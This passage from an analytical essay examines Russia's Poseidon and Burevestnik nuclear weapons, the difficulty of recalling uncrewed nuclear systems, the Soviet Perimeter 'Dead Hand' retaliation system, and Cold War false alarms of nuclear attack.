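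Poseidon's carriers are easier to check, because satellites can photograph a submarine. Belgorod, which is 184 m long and the largest in the Russian fleet, has taken the weapon into Arctic waters for tests. Khabarovsk is the first of three smaller submarines that Russia designed to carry Poseidon. Construction started in 2014, and the navy was supposed to receive it in 2020. Khabarovsk left Severodvinsk for its first sea trials on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited by Nilsen, but the shipyard made no announcement. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet. The naval writer Norman Polmar suggested in January 2026 that Russia intended to build 30 Poseidons for four submarines.

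If Poseidon can cross an ocean by itself, Russia could launch it from its own coast, so it is slightly odd that Russia needs these submarines. Analysts quoted in UNIAN's *РФ спустила на воду новий носій ядерних "Посейдонів"* see the building of a second carrier as a possible sign that the Russian military is not fully confident in the weapon's range. Another explanation is that a submarine can hide the weapon from a first strike and bring it closer to its target.

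Cole noted in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (November 2026) that some of the weapons Putin unveiled in 2018 had reportedly faced technical problems and delays. TSN's summary of the article, *Путін хвалився «непереможною» ядерною зброєю, але супутники показали зовсім іншу картину*, adds that there is very little independent confirmation of whether Poseidon or Burevestnik is ready for use.

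### How long the voyage takes

The best analysis of what these travel times mean for control is *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). It assumes a speed of 70 knots and calculates how long Poseidon would need to reach New York from three places. The table uses the paper's distances, converted to kilometres, and adds the claimed maximum range and two other speeds.

| Voyage | At 100 knots | At 70 knots | At 30 knots |
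|---|---|---|---|
| From near Bermuda, 1,390 km | 7.5 hours | 11 hours | 25 hours |
| From the Denmark Strait, 5,370 km | 29 hours | 41 hours | 4 days |
| From the Barents Sea, 7,400 km | 40 hours | 57 hours | 5.6 days |
| Full claimed range, 10,000 km | 54 hours | 77 hours | 7.5 days |

Russia may be more likely to use the weapon at speeds close to those in the slowest column, since fast vehicles make more noise and a Poseidon that nobody intercepts doesn't need to arrive quickly. Putin has called it quiet, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, disputes that it would be particularly quiet. At 70 knots or more, listening posts in the Atlantic might well detect it, though that would not necessarily give anyone a way to stop it.

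Burevestnik would travel for much less time than Poseidon. The shortest route from Novaya Zemlya to Washington is about 7,000 km, which would take seven and a half hours at the speed of the October test. A long detour to avoid radar could double or triple that time. The shortest flight would take about as long as a crewed American bomber's, but nobody outside Russia knows whether Burevestnik can turn back as a bomber can.

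### Steering without a crew

A vehicle deep underwater cannot use satellite navigation, because the signals die out within centimetres of the surface. It has to rely mainly on inertial navigation, which estimates the vehicle's position by measuring every acceleration and turn and adding them up. Small errors accumulate, and a good ship's system drifts by about a nautical mile (1.85 km) a day, so after three days the position might be wrong by five or six kilometres. That would hardly matter for a warhead of several megatons aimed at a city, but it would matter if the vehicle had to enter a harbour.

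The vehicle could correct its position by measuring the seabed with sonar and comparing the result with a stored map. This requires an accurate map, and the sound the sonar emits could reveal the vehicle.

A Poseidon would meet few obstacles at a depth of 1,000 m in the open Atlantic, but one launched from the Barents Sea could not stay that deep for the whole voyage. The Barents Sea is only about 230 m deep on average, and even the deepest gaps in the underwater ridge between Greenland and Scotland are shallower than 1,000 m. Off New York the water is less than 200 m deep for more than the last 100 km, so the vehicle would end its voyage among wrecks, fishing gear and ships. At 70 knots it would cover 36 m per second, so if its sonar detected an obstacle a kilometre ahead, it would have 28 seconds to avoid it.

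Neither weapon needs modern AI to travel without a crew. A list of waypoints and fixed rules for avoiding obstacles would be enough to reach a port, if they worked reliably. A Russian article cited by Horowitz and colleagues suggests that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. Sutton disagrees, and expects it to operate simply and take fairly direct routes, because simple systems are more reliable. His view seems more likely to be right, because engineers can rarely test the weapon over its full range.

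Putin has said that Poseidon could attack aircraft carriers, which are harder to hit than ports because they move. A carrier travelling at 30 knots could go more than 2,000 km in the 41 hours that Poseidon would need to get from the Denmark Strait to New York. So Russia would have to fire from much closer, send new instructions on the way, or let the weapon search for a carrier and identify it. This last option would go far beyond following a planned route, because software would choose what to destroy. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can select its own targets. They warn that any nuclear weapon with this ability could hit the wrong target, perhaps in a third country, even if people had launched it deliberately.

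### Why it would be hard to call back

Sea water conducts electricity, so a radio wave passing through it sets up electric currents that use up the wave's energy. The strength of the signal falls to about 37 per cent over a distance, in metres, of roughly

δ = 503 / √(σf)

where σ is the conductivity of the water, about 4 siemens per metre, and f is the frequency in hertz. Navies send messages to submarines near the surface at about 20,000 hertz, where δ is 1.8 m. By a depth of 20 m, only about a hundred-thousandth of the signal's strength is left. Lower frequencies go deeper. At 80 hertz δ is 28 m, so a very powerful transmitter can reach a submarine at 100 m or more, although it needs an antenna tens of kilometres long and many minutes to send a few characters. At 1,000 m less than a millionth of a billionth of even that signal would remain.

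A submerged submarine can receive radio orders by trailing a long wire antenna closer to the surface, but that would be difficult at 70 knots. Poseidon could instead slow down and rise at set times to listen for orders. If it did so every six hours, it would travel nearly 800 km at 70 knots between chances to stop it. Sound carries much further than radio underwater, but it travels at about 1.5 km per second, so a message from 5,000 km away would take almost an hour. An enemy could also hear the message and might learn to imitate it.

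Horowitz and colleagues say that the ability to recall the weapon would make a long voyage less dangerous, but that the recall mechanism could fail, partly because underwater radio is so difficult, and would give hackers new opportunities. Any channel that can carry a genuine order to stop might also carry a forged one. This is the old objection to fitting missiles with a destruct command, but here an enemy would have days instead of half an hour to attempt the forgery.

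Even with a working channel, designers have to decide what the vehicle does if it receives no signal. It could stop unless it receives regular permission to continue, or continue unless it receives an order to stop. If Russia wants Poseidon to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government and its transmitters, the weapon has to continue without a signal, because there may be nobody left to send permission. It would then also continue if its antenna broke, even if Moscow had ordered it to stop.

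Burevestnik should be easier to reach than Poseidon, since radio travels well through air and a satellite overhead could relay an order. Stopping it would still be difficult, because unlike a bomber, which can return to its base and land, it would have to come down somewhere with a hot reactor and a nuclear warhead on board. The ships that attend its tests watch for it to fall into the sea and help to recover it, and the accident at Nyonoksa showed how dangerous recovery can be.

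### A ceasefire during the voyage

If Russia launched a Poseidon from the Barents Sea at New York during a nuclear war and the two governments agreed to stop 24 hours later, the weapon, traveling at 70 knots, would still be 33 hours from the city. If Russia could recall it, the Americans would have to trust that the order had got through. If not, Russian negotiators would have to admit that another city was about to be destroyed or hope that the weapon broke down. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a weapon beyond recall would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to a war. Even a Poseidon launched from near Bermuda would take more than ten hours to reach New York.

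Russia could offer to help the Americans find and destroy the weapon. Moscow would know the planned route but only roughly how far the weapon had travelled along it. After 20 hours at 70 knots, a 5 per cent difference in speed would put it about 130 km ahead of or behind its expected position. The navies would have to search a long strip of ocean for a weapon that might be travelling deeper than most submarines can go.

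If a Poseidon's reactor stopped in mid-ocean, the vehicle might sink without anyone knowing, and neither government could tell whether it had failed or was only late. Its reactor and thermonuclear warhead would remain on the seabed, where another country might find them.

These scenarios assume that Poseidon leaves its submarine only when someone orders an attack. William Alberque, a former arms control official for NATO and the United States, suggested that Poseidon could in theory stay at sea for a long time as a second-strike weapon and a means of psychological pressure, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, which relays an article in the *Telegraph*. It would then already be at sea before anyone had decided to use it.

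Horowitz and colleagues distinguish delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes, which do not come back, from launch platforms, such as submarines and bombers, which can patrol and return. They treat uncrewed nuclear platforms as a different kind of risk because, in their view, a government that sends them on patrol has in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a communications link and onboard software. A Poseidon waiting at sea would come close to this, though there is no public evidence that Russia plans to use it that way.

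Most of the information that would settle the question of human control is secret. Russia has not said whether Poseidon or Burevestnik can receive an order after launch, what either does if no order arrives, when the warhead becomes armed, or how far the software can change the route. In 2022 Thomas Siu suggested in the American naval magazine *Proceedings* that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation. This was speculation, and public sources do not establish that the two are connected.

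### The case for slow weapons

Russia's official reason for building both weapons is to get past American missile defences. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences, and according to TASS, Russia started work on Burevestnik after the withdrawal. Russian leaders say they fear that an American first strike could destroy most of their missiles and that interceptors could then shoot down the rest. A weapon that arrives underwater, or flies low from an unexpected direction, avoids interceptors built to hit ballistic warheads in space.

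One can reasonably argue that Poseidon would make nuclear war less likely. A government that must launch its missiles within minutes or lose them may react to a false alarm. If it were sure that a few Poseidons would always get through, it could wait to see whether the warning was real, and the attacker would still have reason to fear retaliation, even if it took three days to arrive.

Horowitz and colleagues partly agree, writing that a Poseidon able to get past American defences might reassure Russian leaders and so improve stability, but they expect the effect to be marginal. A torpedo can only hit targets on or near the coast. Russia also wants to threaten command centres, leadership bunkers and nuclear forces far inland, so Poseidon cannot replace the missiles that Russian leaders fear losing. They add that coastal strikes might matter more between other nuclear rivals, if enough of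 a country's important targets were near the sea. The coastal limit does not apply to Burevestnik, which could fly inland.

Russia does not seem to need the extra assurance at present. It has more than 500 long-range missiles by Podvig's count, many with several warheads each, and the United States has only a few dozen interceptors designed to stop missiles of that range. Much larger American defences would strengthen the Russian argument. The promised benefit also depends on Russia becoming more patient, and there is no public sign of that. Its silo and submarine missiles can still launch within minutes.

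Outside analysts tend to doubt that the weapons have much military use. Richard Connolly, a specialist on Russian defence quoted by Gazzetta.gr, describes Poseidon as a niche capability for the most extreme scenarios and says Russia is not producing it in large numbers. Patrycja Bazylczyk of CSIS, an American think tank, thinks the main purpose of Burevestnik is to put psychological pressure on the United States and the West, according to Focus. An unreliable weapon can serve that purpose, but it would endanger other countries if Russia deployed it.

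Poseidon's size also makes it a poor choice for a limited strike. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state using one nuclear weapon to frighten an enemy into stopping would not want to devastate a large area, since that would invite an equally large response. They think a strike on warships is more plausible. Fear of such a strike might make Western governments more cautious, or it might lead them to threaten a nuclear response, which would make escalation more likely.

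### Who would trust a machine with a nuclear weapon

Horowitz and colleagues expect states that feel less secure to accept more risk from automation. A government confident that its forces would survive a first strike gains little from an uncrewed nuclear weapon and still takes on the risk of accidents, while one that fears losing its ability to retaliate may think the risk worthwhile. A regime that distrusts its own officers has another reason to accept it, because automation lets a small number of trusted people control the weapons.

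Russia fits the first part of this argument well, if its leaders' statements about missile defence are sincere. North Korea, which has announced a nuclear underwater drone, may fit too. But two or three cases are too few to test the argument well, and the countries with the most insecure arsenals are also secretive and fond of dramatic announcements. Russia already has so many missiles that its case suggests fear matters more than actual vulnerability.

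Uncrewed bombers could stay in the air longer than crewed ones. Pilots of the American B-2 have flown missions of up to 40 hours, whereas an uncrewed aircraft has stayed up for 80, and with refuelling one could fly for days. A government could keep such aircraft in the air during a crisis so that a surprise attack on their bases would not destroy them. It could also launch them early and postpone the decision to strike, if the radio link held. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

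The US Air Force has been much more reluctant to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. Its new bomber, the B-21, can carry nuclear weapons and is reportedly "optionally manned", meaning it could fly without a crew. An Air Force planning document from 2013 said that nuclear strikes by uncrewed aircraft might not be technically feasible without new safeguards, and that the service might not consider them even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he expected the B-21 to have a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. These statements show a strong preference for crews but do not permanently rule out uncrewed nuclear missions.

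Horowitz and colleagues link American reluctance to the priority the United States places on keeping people in firm control of its nuclear weapons. They also expect a country that is confident it can retaliate to prefer the systems it already has. With nobody on board, control would depend on radio links and software, and both can fail. In 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation and some communications because of a software fault as they crossed the International Date Line, and the pilots had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. An uncrewed aircraft can be programmed to fly home if it loses contact, but that programming may fail too. Iran gained valuable secret technology when an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down there in 2011, and it might have gained a warhead if the drone had been a nuclear bomber.

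A crew also helps against hackers, because someone on board can switch off a system that is behaving strangely. Designers of an uncrewed aircraft could remove the radio links that a hacker might use, but the aircraft would then be as hard to recall as a Poseidon. An enemy could still plant malicious software through the computers that mechanics use on the ground. In the worst case Horowitz and colleagues consider, which they think less likely, a third party takes over one country's nuclear aircraft and uses it to attack another country, which then retaliates against the wrong government.

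## Perimeter: the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is dead

Perimeter is a Soviet command system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the people who would normally give the order. Engineers began work on it in the 1970s, the military ran a full exercise with it in November 1984, and Russian commanders say it is still in service. Many people call it the Dead Hand, but some former Soviet officials used that name for a fully automatic trigger that, they said, never went into service.

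Most of the public evidence comes from interviews with a few retired officers and designers. They agree about much of the machinery but disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch.

### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

A "decapitation" attack targets a country's leaders and their communications rather than its weapons. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the end of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. A Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. American officials said it could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials did not believe them.

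*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, collected interviews with many of the officials concerned. One of them, General Varfolomei Korobushin, had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that ran the land-based missiles. He said radar would confirm an American attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. This left the leaders nearly 13 minutes to decide, longer than the entire flight of a Pershing II.

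Soviet communications were also fragile. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the rocket forces' science committee, said that only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch 2 per cent of its missiles, while the rocket forces' research institute estimated 10 per cent. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to several chiefs of the General Staff (the top military command), told Hines and colleagues that planners considered a tenth of the arsenal enough to cause unacceptable damage. Kalashnikov's estimate was far below that level, which the institute's estimate only just reached.

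This weakness probably explains the project better than the Pershings do, since they did not arrive in Europe until 1983. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, was one of the people who had to fix it. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he first worked out whether a radio signal could get out of a command post inside a mountain, and then had to perfect a troubled, "partially automatic" system for launching missiles after the Kremlin leadership had been killed.

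### From activation to launch

The fullest accounts of how Perimeter works are Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article in *Wired* based largely on Yarynich. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system. It sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker, which Blair places about 65 km south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the bunker cannot order a launch before it arrives.
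2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as a flash of light, radiation, a jump in air pressure or a shock in the ground.
3. If the sensors detect explosions, the equipment checks whether the bunker can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, and no further signs of attack appear for some time (Thompson suggests between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders.
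4. If the line is dead, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty in the bunker, whatever their rank.
5. A radio signal launches the command rockets, which carry transmitters instead of warheads. For about 30 minutes they fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order to fire.

Rockets solve the problem of broken cables and antennas, because a transmitter 1,000 km up is in direct view of everything within about 3,400 km. The rockets must survive the attack, and Korobushin said their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kg per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos.

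In the exercise on 13 November 1984, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a heavy SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula in the Far East. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them. The exercise was good evidence that the radio links worked, but it could not show how the sensors would behave among real nuclear explosions.

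According to Blair, the SS-18 and the other missiles, even those on trucks, would fire in response to the broadcast without any action by their own crews. A few people in one bunker could therefore launch missiles across the whole country, and nobody further down the chain could refuse, whether or not the bunker crew itself has a choice.

### How automatic it was

The main witnesses gave these accounts:

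| Witness | Role | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | The automatic system exists, but leaders switch it on only in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | Communist Party adviser on the arms industry | Once leaders unblock the system, sensors launch the command rockets |
| Danilevich, 1992 | Adviser to the chiefs of the General Staff | The military rejected automatic launch as too dangerous |
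| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | He designed the automatic trigger, and the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | A crew in a bunker makes the final decision |

Korobushin was the most emphatic, saying that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the system, with "no need for anyone to push a button". But his interview lasted only an hour, and the record is a summary from notes. Kataev also joined in the interview, which was held in his office, although the interviewers generally tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing one another. Kataev's later account therefore only weakly confirms Korobushin's.

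Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed a trigger using seismic, light and radiation sensors. His chief and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down. This account, too, comes from a single interview recorded from notes. Surikov also said that Akhromeev acted on Korobushin's advice, which is hard to explain because Korobushin had told the interviewers nine months earlier that the system existed. Korobushin may have been describing Perimeter as a whole and leaving out the crew, but his remark about the button doesn't fit that reading well.

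Danilevich gave inconsistent accounts within one conversation. He first described a system "they built", in which a missile would take off after a massive strike shook the ground and signal the remaining weapons to fire. A few minutes later he said that the military had rejected the idea because such a system could start a nuclear war by accident. He may have meant that the command rockets went into service but the fully automatic trigger did not. Some of his words are marked unclear in the record, so it is hard to be sure.

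Blair's article did the most to popularise the idea of a doomsday machine. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. However, Blair also wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated. Yarynich replied in the *New York Times* in February 1994, under the headline "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", that the safety catch was human. He and Blair agree that there are people in the bunker but disagree about whether those people decide anything.

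Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* supports Yarynich. It reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system and rejected it in favour of one with a few duty officers in a spherical bunker deep underground. The officers would check that the leadership had activated the system, that contact with it had been lost and that nuclear weapons had exploded, and would then launch the command rockets. Podvig also describes Perimeter as a system that needs a crew. These accounts are less independent than they look, because Hoffman and Thompson both relied a good deal on Yarynich. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) also reports that the system is not wholly automatic, but it relied on Thompson.

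Burr and Savranskaya, who published the Pentagon interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), leave open whether the automatic trigger became operational. They cite Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga for the view that it did.

The Soviet Union probably put the command rockets into service and left the last step to a crew. Surikov and Danilevich lend some support to Yarynich's account, since both said the military rejected the fully automatic version. The evidence for the rockets is much better than the evidence that the crew could refuse to launch, which comes mainly from Yarynich. Perimeter may also have more than one mode, or Russia may have changed it since.

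### What Russia says about it now

Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way of getting a launch order to missiles that could not receive one by other means. That description could apply to either a backup communications system or a dead hand, and he did not explain who would decide to launch. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had been chief of staff of the same forces, told the military weekly *Zvezda* that Perimeter was working and that Russia had improved it. He was less confident about its usefulness, because it could launch only the missiles that survived a first strike, and he thought there might be few of them.

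Both men had an interest in making Russian retaliation look certain, and outsiders cannot check the sensors or the bunker. Even Yarynich was unsure of the details by 2009. He told Thompson that the system was continuously being upgraded and that the "button" might now be some kind of key.

On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel over President Trump's deadline for a ceasefire in Ukraine, Dmitry Medvedev threatened Trump by telling him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand", another name for Perimeter, could be. The next day Trump said that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, does not control the country's nuclear forces, and his remark is no evidence that anyone had activated the system.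 But it showed that a reference to Perimeter could help provoke an American military announcement.

### Whether it makes a leader more patient

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another veteran of the Soviet missile industry, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, and they did not regard it as a danger. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the passage in which Zheleznyakov says it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". As with Poseidon, a leader who is confident that retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real.

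A simple model shows how much difference this might make. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, W the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and L the harm, in the leader's eyes, of failing to retaliate against a real attack. Launching at once makes sense to this leader only if pL is greater than (1 − p)W, or in other words if

p > W / (W + L)

If the leader considers the two harms equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Now suppose that a backup system will retaliate with probability r. Waiting then risks only (1 − r)L, and the threshold becomes

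p > W / (W + (1 − r)L)

With r at 90 per cent, the leader should wait unless the warning is at least 91 per cent likely to be real. With r at 50 per cent, the threshold is 67 per cent. The leader's decision depends on their own estimate of r, so even a system that works perfectly gives them no extra time to decide if they don't trust it.

Perimeter also relies on better evidence than launch on warning does, because it requires nuclear explosions on the ground. A satellite fault like the one that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983 would not have been enough to set it off.

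The theory that Perimeter would let leaders wait before launching is reasonable, but there is little sign that Soviet practice followed it. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a text on Podvig's website, launching on warning was among the main options in Soviet doctrine. Korobushin said that his own main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. The military therefore still went to great trouble to make sure that leaders would not have to wait. Perimeter may have restrained someone in a real crisis, but no known case shows this, and the people who make the claim had worked on Soviet missiles.

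The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a secret doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because the enemy has never heard of it. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says the Soviets feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and had built it partly "to deter themselves". A secret system could still serve that purpose if the Soviet leaders who would have to decide knew about it, but it could not deter the Americans. An American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have thought that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation, and this was the attack Soviet leaders feared.

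Danilevich's interview makes the secrecy look even stranger. He said that Soviet officials had publicly threatened to answer a single American nuclear weapon with their full force, but that the leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do. The Soviet Union therefore publicized an automatic response it did not intend to carry out, while keeping secret the system that came closest to providing one.

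### Sensor errors and the duty crew

When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he answered that it was not switched on. That is reassuring in peacetime, but the system would be on during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Requiring several kinds of evidence protects better against false alarms. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation, and a broken cable produces none of the three.

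Requiring several conditions for a launch is much safer than requiring one only if the conditions are unlikely to occur together by chance. If a false sign of attack and a loss of contact each had a probability of 1 in 100 during a crisis, and were independent, the probability of both would be 1 in 10,000. But one event could cause both. An accident with a nuclear weapon near Moscow would produce real light, radiation and blast, and might also cut the line to the General Staff. A limited strike on the capital could do the same, and the system would then respond to one or two warheads by launching everything that remained. RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand among its three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside early-warning errors and the escalation of a conventional conflict.

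The crew is supposed to catch such mistakes but is badly placed to do so. Thompson describes a soldier alone in a bunker with a checklist, while timers run and every instrument indicates that his country has been destroyed. Soldiers are trained to follow checklists, and this one cannot call anyone who might know better, because he has the authority to launch only when communications are lost. Yarynich, who had spent years on the system, told Thompson that he could not say whether he would push the button.

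His answer is a problem for the argument about patience. In the model above, r includes the chance that the crew goes through with the launch. If officers like Yarynich would refuse half the time, r cannot be higher than 50 per cent, and a leader who knew this would have much less reason to wait. If they would almost never refuse, r can be high, but then the crew is hardly a safeguard. Perimeter can avoid this trade-off only if the crew can tell a false trigger from a real attack and refuses to launch only when the trigger is false. A crew with a separate radio receiver, or a few hours to look for other evidence, might manage this, but one that has to launch vulnerable missiles before the next wave of warheads arrives probably could not.

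### Letters and radio rockets

Each new British prime minister writes letters by hand telling the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines what to do if an attack kills the prime minister. One of the submarines is always on patrol. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement, and placing the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

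A letter of last resort shares a weakness with Perimeter, since the prime minister has to decide without knowing how the war began or who started it. But the letter can order the commander not to retaliate, and nobody has to hurry. The commander of a hidden submarine can spend days listening for signs of life, and the crew still has to cooperate to launch the missiles. People in this position would not all make the same choice. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said that he would have ordered retaliation if he had felt it necessary. Denis Healey, a defence secretary who had been one of the ministers named to decide if the prime minister was dead, said that he would not.

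Britain's arrangement also gives a leader the reason to wait that Perimeter's defenders describe, because waiting out a doubtful warning doesn't remove the ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union had missile submarines too, and Danilevich suggested that a protected reserve of submarines and mobile missiles, with several alternative command centres, was a better solution than automation. But Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines and that heavy land-based missiles were cheaper. A country that keeps most of its warheads in silos has a greater need for a way to launch them after an attack.

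The American Emergency Rocket Communications System used much the same hardware as Perimeter. From 1967 to 1991 the Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters in place of their warheads. If an attack had destroyed the normal links, a commander on the ground or in an airborne command post could have had a launch order recorded and sent up on one of them. The rocket would have broadcast it to missile and bomber crews, who would have checked the codes as usual before acting. Danilevich believed that the Americans had built a dead hand first and that the Soviet Union had copied it, but his interviewer explained that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket.

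The American rockets could only transmit an order, so the United States relied on succession and delegation in case the president was killed. Blair called delegation America's version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry", because commanders could order retaliation under much the same conditions that activated Perimeter: lost contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions at home. The comparison is fair for the conditions, but an American general with delegated authority still depended on crews to turn their keys, while Perimeter's broadcast would go straight to the missiles.

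## False alarms of attack from 1960 to 1995, and what people did about them

Perimeter launches nothing until its sensors detect nuclear explosions. Launch on warning relies on satellites and radars, which have several times given false warnings of attack. In the five best-known cases between 1960 and 1995, people realised in time that the warning was wrong. The American cases are well documented because Congress investigated some of them and the government later declassified many of its papers. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely mostly on what participants said afterwards.

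These incidents are also the closest thing to a test of automated retaliation. For each one, we can work out roughly what a machine would have done if it launched on the first warning, or if it waited for a second kind of sensor to confirm it. A machine that waited for a nuclear explosion would not have launched in any of them, but in a real attack it would launch only after the first warheads had exploded.

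### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

The American radar station at Thule in Greenland began operating on 1 October 1960, to watch for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Ray's Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, describes a plan for two types of radar. Huge fixed antennas would search the sky, and a movable radar would track whatever they found and reduce false alarms. Money was short, and Thule did not get its tracking radar until July 1961.

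On 5 October the search antennas picked up the Moon. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 4,600 km away, about the limit of Thule's range, takes 0.03 seconds, and one from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and if the equipment matches the echo to one of those, the Moon appears to be a few thousand kilometres away.

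Accounts of the reaction differ. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and that some accounts describe calm checking and others panic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history written for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, covers the incident in only a few sentences. It reports that the system predicted no points of impact and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. This version is probably the most reliable, though it omits how long the judgement took.

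A machine that launched whenever the radar reported an attack would probably have launched. A rule requiring confirmation from a second sensor would have prevented the launch, but only because the United States had no other missile-warning sensor in service yet, so the rule would also have prevented retaliation against a real attack.

### A test attack on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained in a memo to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the display to other command centres. The memo is attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, written by the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser.

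Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. Test software had somehow got into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

SAC and the Pentagon's war room also received data directly from the satellites and radars. Within a minute, officials there noticed that these sensors were working normally and showed no attack. The war room convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone call among senior officers. The next level of call would have brought in the president. The officers judged the alarm false within six minutes of its start. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

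Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event with full access to the facts, although he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

One account of this alarm may describe the false alarm of 3 June 1980 instead. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back and said 2,200. By Gates's account, those two calls convinced Brzezinski that the United States had to retaliate, and he was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems saw nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests November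 1979. But the June 1980 alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and it came from a fault that turned zeros into 2s, which might explain the figure of 2,200. Odom was also on the line that night, and the National Security Archive quotes him describing the call as "eerie".

A machine that relied only on NORAD's display would have retaliated against an apparent all-out attack, but one that also compared the display with the sensor data would have found the discrepancy about as quickly as the officers did.

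### A faulty chip, 1980

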